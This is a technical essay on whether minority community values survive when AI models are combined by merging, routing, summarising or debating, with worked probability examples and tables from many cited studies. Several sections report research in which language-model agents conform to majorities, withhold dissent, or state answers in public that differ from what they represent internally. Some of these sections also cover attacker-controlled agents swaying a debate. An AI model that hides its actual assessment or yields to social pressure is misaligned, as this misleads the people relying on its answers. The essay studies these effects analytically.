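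Suppose the four adapters would change one parameter by +0.2, +0.3, +0.1 and −0.5. A plain average is 0.025, because the fourth adapter's change almost cancels the other three. The election discards the −0.5 because the sum is positive, leaving a merged change of about +0.2. The fourth adapter's change could be kept instead if it were larger than the other three combined, because the election counts the size of the changes. A view isn't stored in a single parameter, so it may survive even if many of its changes are discarded, but the election removes opposing changes that averaging would include.

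| Qwen2.5-7B | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Base model | 41.2 |
| Plain average of the four adapters | 46.4 |
| Election merge, no further training | 35.7 |
| Election merge, then ordinary preference training | 46.4 |
| Full method | 49.0 |

The election merge by itself did worse than the base model. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of demanding user requests, was 0.3%, compared with 29.8% for the base model. Kim and Lee found that its output distribution had moved sharply away from those of all four adapters. Further training fixed this, and the full method beat plain averaging by 1.7 to 4.2 points across four base models. But plain averaging had a smaller training budget, and it matched the election merge after ordinary further training.

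The last stage of the full method also trains the merged model to imitate the average of the four adapters' logits. This target is an equal-weight logarithmic pool, the rule that favors compromise. Using it does little harm with these four values because they mostly agree. According to the conflict rates Tsoi and Dönmez measured in the same dataset, helpfulness agrees with each of the other three on more than 80% of the pairs.

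### One community among ten

The components in all these experiments represent qualities of an answer rather than groups of people. Most tests merge two components, and the largest text merges combine four. Helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes conflict, but they often concern different questions, so a merged model can score well on both by explaining a recipe and refusing to explain how to make a poison. But the communities in the doctor's question want different answers to the same question, and one reply can't satisfy both. The closest test of such a case is Lou and colleagues' merge of reward models, where the merged model did no better than guessing on either aim.

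None of these studies measures what happens to a small group's view when many models are merged, but the first-order link gives a prediction. Suppose one component in ten has the minority probabilities from before, the other nine have the majority probabilities, and all are weighted equally. Linear pooling would give the family-first answer 8.9% of the time, compared with about 2.1% for the merged model.

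The studies' measurements could easily miss a loss of minority values. The studies report average reward-model scores, win rates judged by GPT-4 and benchmark accuracy, and none compares the merged model's answers with the spread of answers in a population. If most test questions are ones everyone agrees on, a merged model could give the majority's answer to every question people disagree on and its average score would drop only slightly.

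## Can a router choose the right values for each context?

Pooling and merging usually apply the same mixing weights to every question. A router chooses new weights for each input, so the minority component could produce the whole answer to a question about a terminal diagnosis and have no influence on one about parking. Whether this preserves a minority view depends on how strongly the router concentrates weight on one component and on what information it uses to choose.

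### Turning scores into weights

A router gives each component a score and converts the scores into weights. If G_k(x) is the score of component k for the input x, its weight is

p_k(x) = exp(G_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(G_j(x))

The weights sum to one. Many routers then keep only the few components with the largest weights. When the components are LoRA adapters on one base model, a layer with original parameters W computes

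output = W · x + Σ p_k(x) · B_k · A_k · x

where x stands for the activations that reach the layer. This is weight merging with weights that change from one input to the next, so a router that can't decide produces a merged model. Suppose the doctor's question gets a score of 2 for the minority adapter and 0 for the majority one. The weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and if merging behaves like logarithmic pooling, the answers are family-first 70% of the time and hospital policy 28%. The minority component alone would give 80% and 19%. With equal scores, hospital policy comes out on top, as in an equal-weight merge. The minority view therefore stays whole only if the router gives its component nearly all the weight.

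*LoRA-Mixer* (Li, Song et al., 2025) routes each token separately and keeps the top three adapters. On a sentiment task and a grammar task, accuracy rose as the number of adapters went from one to three, and adding more could lower it. Several adapters can each help answer a question that has a correct answer, but on a question where values conflict, the second and third adapters bring in other people's values. A designer who wants to keep a view whole should therefore probably use one adapter, chosen once per question rather than once per token.

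Routing works well when topics are easy to tell apart. On each of seven benchmarks, including medicine, mathematics and programming, a routed system built on Llama 3 8B beat an adapter trained for that task alone by 0.1 to 1.7 points. The router needed only 2,000 training examples. On three language tasks outside its training, the system beat the plain base model by 0.2 to 0.6 points. A community without an adapter would probably get much the same answers as the base model gives.

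### The question, the request and the person

A router that reads only the question can choose the component that suits the topic. Zheng and colleagues use the question's content to choose which values to steer by. This would work for the question about mourning customs, where only the minority's component adds anything. But a conflict question like the doctor's reads the same whichever community the patient belongs to, so the router has to treat both communities alike, either by choosing one side for everybody or by mixing the two.

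A router can choose values based on a preference that the user states. Under this standard, called the steerable target, an answer is appropriate to the context if it faithfully follows the request. Users can also change the request or ask for a view that isn't their own. When Zheng and colleagues tested their system on this target, it selected the one draft that best matched the requested value. They concluded that the result depended mainly on how faithful that draft was, not on combining several drafts. This approach requires users to know that they can ask, and the system needs a component that fits the request. Kim and Lee build the request into training by writing the value's name and a score from 1 to 5 into each adapter's prompt.

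The remaining signal a router can use is who the user is. *CuMA* (2026) describes a router that takes a profile such as country Thailand, religion Buddhism, age 55, and rewrites it as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand". A fixed language model converts the phrase into a list of numbers, with related groups getting similar numbers, and the router uses these to choose among adapters. The separate adapters are meant to keep conflicting values out of a single set of parameters. The similar numbers are meant to let the router handle groups it never saw in training, but a small religious community could then get answers suited to a larger group with similar numbers.

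Under this signal, an answer is appropriate if it fits the group in which the system has placed the user, even if it doesn't fit the user. This invites stereotyping. A minority component that represents its community perfectly still gives family-first answers to the doctor's question four-fifths of the time. A woman from that community who wants to hear her own diagnosis would usually get advice to tell her family, because the router had identified her community correctly. The risk is greater when the system infers the profile from a name or writing style instead of asking for it, since users can't correct a guess they don't know about. Asking users what they want avoids most of these problems.

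### Choosing the experts nearest to a request

Two recent systems route among adapters for users who want different things. In V-RoLoRA (Findings of ACL 2026), Wang and colleagues train a router over LoRA adapters for steerable pluralism. Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, start from a preference that the user states as a list of weights, such as 5/9 for helpfulness, 3/9 for harmlessness and 1/9 for humour.

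Their method builds its experts from existing models, each of which other developers trained for one objective. It subtracts the base model's parameters from each model's and compresses the difference into a LoRA adapter. It then merges some of these into adapters for mixed preferences, such as half helpfulness and half harmlessness, because adding single-objective adapters together may work poorly in the middle of the preference range. Finally, it keeps the adapters fixed and trains small routers, each for one mix of preferences. Each router learns to choose adapters based on the text being processed.

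When it is used, the system finds the experts whose preferences are nearest to the user's and weights them to reproduce the request. For the request above, a later version of *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* gives a weight of 2/9 to the helpfulness expert, 1/3 to the expert in all three objectives equally, and 4/9 to the expert in helpfulness and harmlessness. Their contributions to helpfulness are 2/9, 1/9 and 2/9, which add up to the requested 5/9. The rule must involve more than picking the three nearest experts. The expert in helpfulness and humour is slightly nearer to this request than the pure helpfulness expert, but after swapping it in for the pure helpfulness expert, no mixture with positive weights would match the request.

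Li, Du and colleagues train each router to improve whichever objective has the largest weighted shortfall from a reference point. This could help minority values, because a system trained to maximise a weighted average can do well overall while neglecting an objective with a small weight. In their comparison, training on the weighted average often drifted to the extremes of the range and became unstable, while training on the largest shortfall stayed stable.

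Across seven tests with two objectives each, the method beat rewarded soups, which merges the models' weights, and a method that averages the models' logits. It also beat a model retrained to read preferences from its prompt in five of the seven. The retrained model did better at a few settings, including some that traded helpfulness against harmlessness. Li, Du and colleagues suspect that the retrained model is better at handling strong conflicts, which are the relevant ones for minority values.

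They also tested five objectives from HelpSteer. The table shows the complexity and verbosity scores when all five objectives were weighted 0.2 each, and when these two were weighted 0.33 each and the other three 0.11 each.

| Method | Complexity, equal | Complexity, favoured | Verbosity, equal | Verbosity, favoured | Average of all five, favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged weights | 37.3 | 40.5 | 41.9 | 44.3 | 58.9 |
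| Averaged logits | 40.0 | 42.9 | 45.9 | 48.1 | 60.5 |
| Preferences in the prompt | 41.1 | 44.0 | 43.8 | 49.9 | 59.6 |
| Hierarchical experts | 42.8 | 43.2 | 47.5 | 49.3 | 62.1 |

The hierarchical experts had the best average, but they responded least to the user's request. Their complexity score rose by only 0.4 points when the user asked for more complexity, compared with about 3 points for each of the other methods. The prompt-based model scored higher than they did on both objectives the user favoured. The average in the last column counts all five objectives equally. Weighting the scores by the user's preferences cuts the hierarchical experts' lead over the prompt-based model from 2.5 points to 1.1.

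The experiments also provide little evidence about communities. The later version covers 16 objectives, including humour, mathematics, code and the length of the model's reasoning, but none is the outlook of a community or a moral tradition. Li, Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on existing single-objective models, which may not be available. A small community is unlikely to have one. In a removal test, a single extra adapter for a mixed preference improved results markedly near that preference, but performance dropped off elsewhere. People with unusual preferences therefore need an expert close to their own position.

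A single model might do the same job without a router. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to judge situations from a stated value, with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers matching the known labels. On Value Kaleidoscope, the best version improved on Modular Pluralism by 18.0% and on ordinary supervised training by 2.5%, so most of its lead over Modular Pluralism seems to have come from training directly on the task. The comparison doesn't show that a single model would beat a router with components better suited to the questions.

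### One minority question in twenty

Suppose 5% of questions call for the minority model and the router is right 95% of the time on both kinds of question. It would then route 10,000 questions as follows.

| | Sent to minority model | Sent to majority model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 that call for the minority model | 475 | 25 |
| 9,500 that call for the majority model | 475 | 9,025 |

Half of the questions that reach the minority model don't belong there. The router recognises minority questions well, but it also misroutes 5% of majority questions, which are so common that these errors are as numerous as the minority questions it routes correctly. If only 1% of questions called for the minority model, about 84% of the questions it received would be misplaced.

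Overall accuracy, the usual summary figure, hides this, because a router that never chose the minority model would also be right on 95% of all questions. An evaluator needs two figures instead: the share of minority questions that reach the minority model, and the share of the minority model's questions that belong there. The designer will face pressure to raise the second, because in the example, for every minority user who gets a fitting answer, a majority user gets one that seems out of place. To raise it to 90% without losing more minority questions, the router would have to misdirect fewer than 0.6% of majority questions. Requiring a higher score before choosing the minority model is an easier way to reduce complaints, but it sends more minority questions to the majority model.

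Rare questions are also harder for a router to learn. A random sample of 2,000 training examples, the number that worked well for LoRA-Mixer, would contain about 100 minority questions if they made up 5% of the data, and about 20 if they made up 1%. A designer could include more, but the router would then tend to overestimate how often they occur in real use.

### The push towards equal use

During training, a router can settle on a few components and leave the rest idle. Designers often add a load-balancing term, a penalty for uneven use, to prevent this. Li, Song and colleagues give the common form as

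penalty = α · Σ p̄_k · f̄_k

where p̄_k is the average weight of component k over all inputs, f̄_k is the share of inputs on which it has the largest weight, and α sets the strength. Suppose the router always gives full weight to one component. Correct routing in the example above then has a penalty of α times 0.05² + 0.95², or 0.905α. Splitting the questions evenly between the two models reduces it to 0.5α.

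The penalty therefore pushes the router to overuse a rarely needed component. An even split of the 10,000 questions would give the minority model 5,000, at least 4,500 of which would not belong there. The effect should be smaller in practice because the penalty competes with the ordinary training objective, and it would probably shift mainly the questions the router is unsure about. If the adapters kept learning while the router trained, the minority adapter would also learn from majority questions and lose some of what made it different. Freezing the adapters, as Li, Du and colleagues do, prevents that. These effects are inferred from the formula, and neither team tested a component that few questions need.

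When Li, Song and colleagues trained with this penalty alone, the router ignored the content of medical, mathematical and programming questions and used the adapters about evenly. They added a second term that makes each routing decision more selective while keeping overall use balanced. With 2,000 training examples, this raised average accuracy from 77.3% to 79.3%, but accuracy rose only 0.4 points with 10,000 examples and fell slightly with 4,000 and 6,000. More selective decisions should help to keep a minority view intact, but training still pushes the router to use the adapters equally overall.

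Their check for idle adapters used 1,000 questions drawn evenly from seven benchmarks. Each of the six adapters handled between 15% and 18% of the load, close to an even split of 16.7%. No adapter had fallen out of use, but an even sample can't show what happens to an adapter that only a few questions need.

Components do fall out of use in other systems. Some specialists in *Branch-Train-Merge* sat idle, and some values in Zheng and colleagues' system were rarely chosen. A router may rarely choose a component because it neglects that component's values or because those values seldom matter. To tell which, an evaluator would need to collect questions on which people from that tradition say their view matters, and check how often the router chooses their component.

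### Whole for some, hidden from others

Linear pooling with population weights gives every family the family-first answer 24.7% of the time. A router that uses only one component for each family gives that answer 80% of the time to minority families it identifies and 1% of the time to those it doesn't. If it identifies half of them and misclassifies no majority families, minority families get the family-first answer, which is their community's usual one, about 40% of the time on average. That is better for them than pooling. But family-first answers then make up only 12.9% of answers across the population, about half the share the distributional target requires, and the minority families it doesn't identify are far worse off than under pooling.

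On average, routing does better for minority families than pooling whenever the router recognises a larger share of them than the minority's weight in the pool. That threshold is 30% here, and 5% for a community with 5% of the weight. A router can therefore seem a large improvement for a small community while reaching only one member in ten. It will probably miss the members whose writing least resembles its training texts, such as younger people or those who have adopted the majority's language, and an average over the community won't reveal them.

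Routing also hides the minority view from the majority. A majority family would almost never learn that some people tell the family first, so a system that routes well for the steerable target can fail the Overton one. A designer could reduce both problems by having the system present all the main answers together whenever the router is unsure. The gating weights don't reliably show when the router is unsure, because they depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of −8 and −10 give the same weights, 0.88 and 0.12, as scores of 2 and 0, even if −8 means that neither component fits. The system would have to check the scores themselves or give the router a "none of these" option.

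## Does a minority view survive when models summarise or debate?

Unlike routing, combining the components through text can show every user a minority view, because every component writes something and the final answer can draw on all of it. But a view can disappear when one model summarises the others' comments or when the components debate, and there is no mixing weight that an engineer could inspect to detect the loss.

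### What a summary does to a few dissenting comments

Suppose ten community models comment on the doctor's question and three of the comments favour telling the family first. A faithful summary would include that position, the reasons for it and the number of comments that supported it. The summary "most would tell the patient first, though some stress the family's role" weakens the position, since someone can stress the family's role and still tell the patient first. The summary "doctors should tell the patient and the family together" blends the positions into one that none of the ten models proposed. All three summaries mention the family, so searching for that word wouldn't distinguish them.

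Such losses are common. In the 2024 Modular Pluralism test, only about half of the comments left a recognisable trace in the final answer. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), a position paper, argues that models should represent minority viewpoints faithfully even when aggregating towards the majority. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured how far 18 language models fall short of this standard when given opinions written by people.

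The researchers chose ten questions about technology, social media and public policy and collected 300 opinions on each from people in the United States. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, read a model's summary and rated, among other things, how well it represented their view. The researchers used these ratings to train a small judge model that scores any pair of opinion and summary from 0 to 1. The judge's scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.48, compared with 0.20 for the best general-purpose model in the same role.

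For two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, the team gathered 1,000 new opinions on each and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Summaries from all 18 models were worse at representing the people who said yes than the rest. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. One point on the raters' five-point scale corresponds to 0.125 on the judge's scale, so the tariff gap is about two thirds of a point and the AI gap about a sixth. When the team split the opinions at random, the gap was 0.001 to 0.002.

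The people who said yes were not necessarily a minority in the sense used here. Some wrote that they were unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, as many others had. The team therefore also used a program to find opinions whose content was unusual. Summaries represented these less well too, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. But on tariffs the program looked for unusual opinions within each camp, so it picked out people with odd reasons, such as one who thought tariffs would restart conversations about race. This group overlapped by less than 10% with the people who said yes. Neither comparison shows directly how the smaller of two camps fared, which is what a family-first community would want to know.

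The score also can't distinguish a view that the summary left out from one that it softened. Some of the gap may come from the judge, which could give hesitant or oddly worded opinions lower scores regardless of the summary. Still, the gap appeared under both definitions, and it is evidence that a summariser underrepresents people whose views differ from most, even when it isn't told to favour anyone.

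Some systems are designed to find agreement. Bakker and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how much each person would approve of a statement, then used the predictions to steer another model towards statements with wide approval. The Habermas Machine, a later system from Google DeepMind, drafts a group statement from participants' written opinions, then adds a step in which it collects their objections and revises the draft. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, reported that participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators, and that the successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position.

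The round of criticism seems the more useful idea for minorities because it gives dissenters a chance to restore what the draft dropped. Component models could criticise a summary in the same way. But a statement can include a dissenting view and still reach the majority's conclusion. That may satisfy a group that wants common ground, though it would not meet the Overton target, which requires the family-first answer to appear as an answer in its own right. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish and colleagues, 2023) instead produces a slate of several statements meant to represent the population. If a slate has four places, awarded in proportion to support, a community with 30% of the population gets a statement of its own.

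### How readily models give in

Debate may preserve a minority view better than summary does, because a component model can respond to an argument that misdescribes its view. This depends on the model keeping that view when the others disagree. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested this with BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. Each model answered first alone, then after six scripted peers had all given the same answer. The conformity rate is the share of questions the model got right alone but wrong after seeing the peers' answers.

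The peers behaved in three ways. In one version, they gave a wrong answer. In the trust version, they were right in earlier rounds and wrong in the last. In the doubt version, they were wrong in earlier rounds and right in the last, so a model that erred had rejected a correct answer from peers that had been wrong before.

| Model | Wrong peers | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
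| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

Only the first two columns show models yielding to a majority, and their averages are 23.5% and 31.3%. The study's largest effect of group size came from the doubt version, where Llama 3 70B's rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the number of agreeing peers dropped from six to three. That fall reflects suspicion of unreliable peers more than a minority's chances against a majority. A smaller majority also didn't always make models yield less. In the trust version, Qwen2 72B gave in more often when one of the six peers disagreed with the others (39.9%) than when all six agreed (about 30%).

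These questions mostly have correct answers, so a model that changes its answer when six others disagree may be acting sensibly. That justification is weaker for contested social norms. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) uses 100 scenarios written with GPT-5.4's help, such as a homeowners' association that wants to phase out petrol leaf blowers. Each scenario had 20 agents. The prompts gave 16 of them private reasons to oppose the policy, and told these agents that they wanted to fit in and that others seemed to support it. The other four supported it openly.

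Across eight models, between 64% and 94% of the opponents' public statements were neutral or supportive. When YS removed both the hint about the others' views and the wish to fit in, the range was still 52% to 92%. Group size made little difference in a smaller test of GPT-4o-mini on 30 scenarios, where the rate stayed between 55% and 65% in groups of 10 to 40 agents. Group size may affect the other models differently.

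The opponents in this study were 80% of the group, which makes the result more worrying for anyone who measures opinion by counting statements. If each of the 16 opponents spoke once and conformed at these rates, between one and six of them would voice opposition. A reader of the transcript would then estimate their share of the group at between 5% and 29%. A real minority would start with fewer speakers, so the same rates would leave even fewer voicing its view.

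### Agreement on contested questions

*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) comes closest to a debate about values. Wan, Wu and colleagues took 710 moral disputes from Reddit on which human annotators had disagreed, and 1,044 contested topics from the news. They broke each case into short factual statements and marked those that could change a reader's judgment if left out. Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned answer, yes or no, then discussed the case with the others for three rounds. The models were GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5, and usually one model played all the agents in a discussion.

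The team measured disagreement by the entropy of the agents' answers. With five agents, it would be 0.67 for a three-to-two split, 0.50 for four to one and zero for unanimity, using natural logarithms. Entropy fell steadily from round to round for GPT-4.1, the model whose results the team plots, but this doesn't show which side gave way, because entropy falls in either case. In 59% to 76% of cases, the group's final majority matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Discussion seems to pull the agents back towards what the underlying model already favoured, though some groups may have started out leaning that way.

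Community models built as adapters on one shared base may drift towards the base model's default answers if their assigned differences fade in conversation. A minority view that matches those answers would then do better than one that doesn't, whatever the size of the community behind it.

The arguments for a view can also disappear before the view does. After three rounds, between 22% and 72% of the important facts no longer appeared in any agent's messages. Discussion itself caused much of the loss. On news topics, GPT-4.1 lost 19% of these facts when each agent continued alone for three rounds and 68% when the agents talked to one another. When Wan and colleagues told agents to be stubborn, the agents disagreed for much longer but lost nearly as many facts. In the doctor's case, the family-first component might still vote "family" at the end without giving any reason in its message.

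Groups of people lose minority answers too. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human group chats about a logic puzzle with chats among three language models. When one of the three models started with the right answer, the group ended below that member's starting score in 46% to 51% of cases. The comparable human groups, of which there were only 96, did so in 53% to 79% of cases. The models followed majorities more often, settled on an answer earlier, and were more likely to leave out an answer that only one member had. People almost always mentioned such answers early and dropped them more slowly.

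### When a minority can recover

Whether a minority view spreads or disappears in a debate depends on how often its holders withhold it. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, analysed this for questions with two answers, one of them right. Each agent in their model holds a private answer and states a public one. If most of the messages it sees contradict its private answer, it states the majority's answer with probability c, the withholding rate. If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a.

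An agent that states its real answer may reconsider it. The chance of that is ρ times the share of visible messages that disagree with it, and an agent that reconsiders ends up with the right answer with probability r. A very small minority that starts with the right answer grows only if

(1 − c) · γ > c · a, where γ = ρ(2r − 1)

The left side is the rate at which open dissent wins agents over, and the right side is the rate at which silence turns into acceptance. Solving for c gives a critical withholding rate of γ/(γ + a). With a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, γ is 0.6, so the minority can win the group over as long as its members hide their view less than about 55% of the time.

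Mansuri and colleagues tested this with nine language models on puzzles that a group can solve only by sharing clues. Groups gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate was above their critical rate. Forcing every agent to withhold nearly eliminated the gain.

Under this formula, the minority does much worse when neither answer is right. For the doctor's question, r must be the chance that an agent who reconsiders ends up with the minority's answer. If reconsidering is equally likely to lead to either answer, r is 0.5 and γ is zero. The critical rate is then also zero, so a small minority shrinks whenever its members sometimes withhold and sometimes accept what they said. This goes beyond what Mansuri and colleagues tested, but it explains why results about truth winning through debate don't carry over to values. Agents tend to move towards a correct answer, but they have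 no such tendency towards a community's preference unless the base model already leans that way.

### What a transcript leaves out

An agent that changes its answer may have changed only what it writes. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested for this by looking inside the model. Their questions depend on a middle step that nobody writes down. To complete "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", a model has to work out that the country is Spain. Three scripted peers then insist on Rome. If the model also writes "Rome", a tool called the Jacobian lens can show whether "Spain" is still present in its internal activations. The lens translates those activations into the words they are steering the model towards.

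The table shows the share of agents that gave in, followed by how much more often the original middle step appeared among the lens's top 100 words than an unrelated control did. The last two columns cover only agents that gave in.

| Model | Gave in | Middle step, own first answer in view | Middle step, own first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
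| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that had publicly switched still represented the step that led to their first answer. When the researchers hid the agent's own first answer, this held for all four. The agent can therefore work out "Spain" from the question again while writing "Rome", without rereading its old answer. Hiding the first answer also made Qwen3.5-4B give in on 89% of questions instead of 8%. Ni and Zou call what they found a represented premise, not a belief. A question about values has no intermediate step like "Spain" to look for, so nobody can yet run the same test on the family-first view.

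Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found a gap in the opposite direction. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds while up to three of them, controlled by an attacker, repeated a false answer. After each round, the researchers asked every ordinary agent for its answer in a separate call the others couldn't see. When the attacker controlled three agents, the ordinary agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in the chat in only 19.7%. Most of the agents that had switched privately either ignored the false answer in public or hedged.

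Much of the contrast between the two studies probably comes from what they showed the agents. In Ni and Zou's study, peers stated a unanimous answer just before the agent had to give its own, which put pressure on what the agent said. In Huang and colleagues' study, the attackers were a persistent minority in a chat where an agent could say anything or change the subject. Neither study shows which result to expect when value-specialised models disagree. Both show that counting views in the chat can mislead, because an agent may still work from a view that seems to have disappeared, or agents may have privately dropped a view that still seems to have support.

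Asking the agents to explain themselves helps little. Weng and colleagues questioned two models about 514 cases in which the models had followed their peers. Llama 3 70B reported the influence in 160 of its 254 cases, but Qwen2 72B did so in only 7 of 260.

### Remedies

The remedies that are easiest to apply are instructions, and their effects depend heavily on the model. Mansuri and colleagues found that telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding and increased the gain from discussion. Weng and colleagues found that having models double-check their answers cut Llama 3 70B's conformity rate in the trust version from 44.4% to 22.8%, but raised Qwen2 72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%, because Qwen2 tended to side with the majority when it reconsidered.

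YS tried revealing the dissent. When one agent announced its concerns and asked if it was alone, opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48% of scenarios with GPT-4o and 9% with Llama 3.3 70B. When the agent added that several others privately agreed, the figures were 64% and 47%. Reporting an anonymous poll in which 80% opposed the policy worked less well than claiming private agreement, at 25% and 36%. Kimi-K2.7 did not shift in response to any of the three messages. This is a problem for designers who hope to protect a minority by telling the component models how many people hold each view, since the poll result was a weaker prompt than the claim of private agreement and one model did not respond to it.

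Using different underlying models slows the loss of evidence. In Wan and colleagues' news debates, a mix of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the important facts after three rounds, compared with 36% for three GPT versions. Tak and colleagues tested several interventions from research on human groups, such as revealing each model's first answer at the start, and found modest improvements.

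*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to correct the majority vote after a debate without changing the debate itself. Three models from different companies debated 1,754 benchmark questions and split two to one on 686 of them. The lone model was right on 175 of these (25.5%). The team trained a small classifier on 22 features of each debate, including whether the minority held its position throughout, whether it brought new arguments, and how many agents switched sides without giving a reason. The classifier overturns the majority only when its confidence passes a threshold set to keep at least 95% of correct majority answers.

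When the method overturned a majority, it corrected a wrong answer 81.2% of the time and replaced a right answer with a wrong one the rest of the time. Accuracy improved on all six benchmarks. A language model that judged the debates was less accurate than the original majority vote, perhaps because it makes the same mistakes as the debaters.

The classifier learned from questions with known answers, so it can't learn from the doctor's question, which has none. Even a perfect version would only swap one community's answer for the other's. Its signals could still help detect real disagreement, since a minority that keeps its position and keeps bringing new reasons is a good sign of one. Even if the debate goes badly, a system that detects such a disagreement could print both answers instead of choosing. It could also show each component's first answer, written before any discussion, next to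 the final text.

### Prompted views and trained values

In the debates described here, the agents either got their views from a prompt or had no special outlook. None was a model trained on one community's writing, whose values might survive debate better or worse than prompted ones. An agent rereads a prompted view at every turn, yet YS's agents still said something else. Trained values are in the parameters, as facts are, and Huang and colleagues' results on facts are discouraging. Two of their models had the right answers to the same 85% of questions beforehand, but one abandoned a quarter of those answers and the other four fifths.

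Training might also make a component more stubborn. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a single attacker among ten agents left 44.8% of the ordinary agents with the false answer, and three attackers left 60.5%, compared with 0.6% when there was no attacker. The attackers never gave in, though their arguments were no better than anyone else's. In a debate between community models, the same stubbornness could preserve a small community's view to the end or let it take over the group. A designer who trains one component to hold its position and leaves the others easy to persuade in effect decides which view wins, whatever share of the population each component represents.

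## What weight should a minority view get?

We can judge whether a system has averaged a view away only against a stated target, and choosing a target includes deciding how much weight each community gets. A family-first share of 24.7% is right if designers want to match the population, but too low if they want to give two traditions equal weight.

### Four ways to set the weights

Suppose again that each community values its own answer at 1, hospital policy at 0.6 and the other community's answer at 0. The first three rows below show linear pooling with different weights. The last two show methods that choose answers directly by their value to the communities, with the final row included for comparison.

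| Rule | A: patient first | B: family first | C: hospital policy | Value to majority | Value to minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population share | 0.563 | 0.247 | 0.190 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Double weight for each minority member | 0.435 | 0.375 | 0.190 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Equal weight per component | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.190 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
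| Highest average value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Weighting by population share counts every person once. Nobody gains by dividing a community into smaller ones, since the parts have the same total weight as the whole. But the view of a community with 2% of the population appears in only one answer in fifty, so most users will never see it.

Giving each component model equal weight treats its view as a position in a debate. Having fewer supporters doesn't weaken the reasons for telling the family first, and a system that lays out arguments has little need to know how many people hold each view. Equal weights also matched survey results slightly better than population weights did in Wu and colleagues' tests, though that may only reflect errors in their models.

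Designers can also give a small group more than its share without making it equal to the largest. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Who Should We Listen to More?* when deciding whose feedback to collect. Each member of a chosen group counts γ times as much as anyone outside it, and the weights are rescaled to sum to one. With γ = 2, the family-first community's weight rises from 30% to 46%, and a community of 5% would rise to 9.5%. The argument for this rule is that some applications are meant to serve particular people, such as a tutoring assistant for students who prefer guiding questions to short answers. But γ has no natural value, and setting it to about 2.3 gives the same result here as equal weighting.

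The fourth rule comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to maximise the lowest score that any group gives it, so that no group is served badly. In the hospital example, the model answers with hospital policy every time. The minority gets 0.6, more than from any of the pools, but the model never gives the minority's own answer. If both communities valued hospital policy below 0.5, the model would split its answers evenly between A and B. Group size makes no difference, so a community of 3% has as much influence as one of 30%.

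### Duplicated and missing components

Suppose a population has two equal halves, and developers have built four community models for the half that writes more online and one for the other. Weighting the five models equally then gives the first half 80% of the influence and the second half 20%. If the first four models favour telling the patient first and the fifth favours telling the family first, the family-first answer appears 16.8% of the time, compared with 40.5% if the two halves had equal influence.

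The designer can fix this by giving each group a weight and then dividing that weight among the group's models, so that the four models get an eighth each and the fifth gets a half. This requires knowing which models represent the same people. Measuring how similar their answers are can help, but two religious communities may agree about nearly everything and each still expect a voice. The designer has to decide whether to count people, communities or distinct positions. The worst-off rule avoids the problem, because copying a group doesn't change which group has the lowest score.

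Duplicate answers cause similar trouble in preference training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that such training ranks answers exactly as a Borda count does if the reward model can score every answer freely and has unlimited comparisons. They also explain that a Borda count is sensitive to near-copies. Suppose the candidates include four wordings of the family-first answer, and everyone ranks the wordings in the same order. With weights of 0.7 for the majority and 0.3 for the minority, the best family-first wording scores 3.6 points and "patient first" scores 3.5, so the minority answer wins. The best wording beats its three copies in both communities' rankings, while "patient first" beats them only in the majority's.

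The remedy that Halpern and colleagues describe gives an answer less weight when many other answers are close to it, but someone still has to define when two answers count as close.

Reweighting can't make up for a view that no component represents. In a linear pool, an answer's share can't exceed the largest share that any component gives it. If every model gives the family-first answer 1%, the pool gives it 1% whatever the weights. Logarithmic pooling can lift an answer above that limit when the components disagree about the alternatives, but the increase doesn't come from anyone who holds the view. The worst-off rule fails too, because it takes the minimum only over the groups on its list. Only a new component or new data from the missing community can help.

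### One reward for everybody

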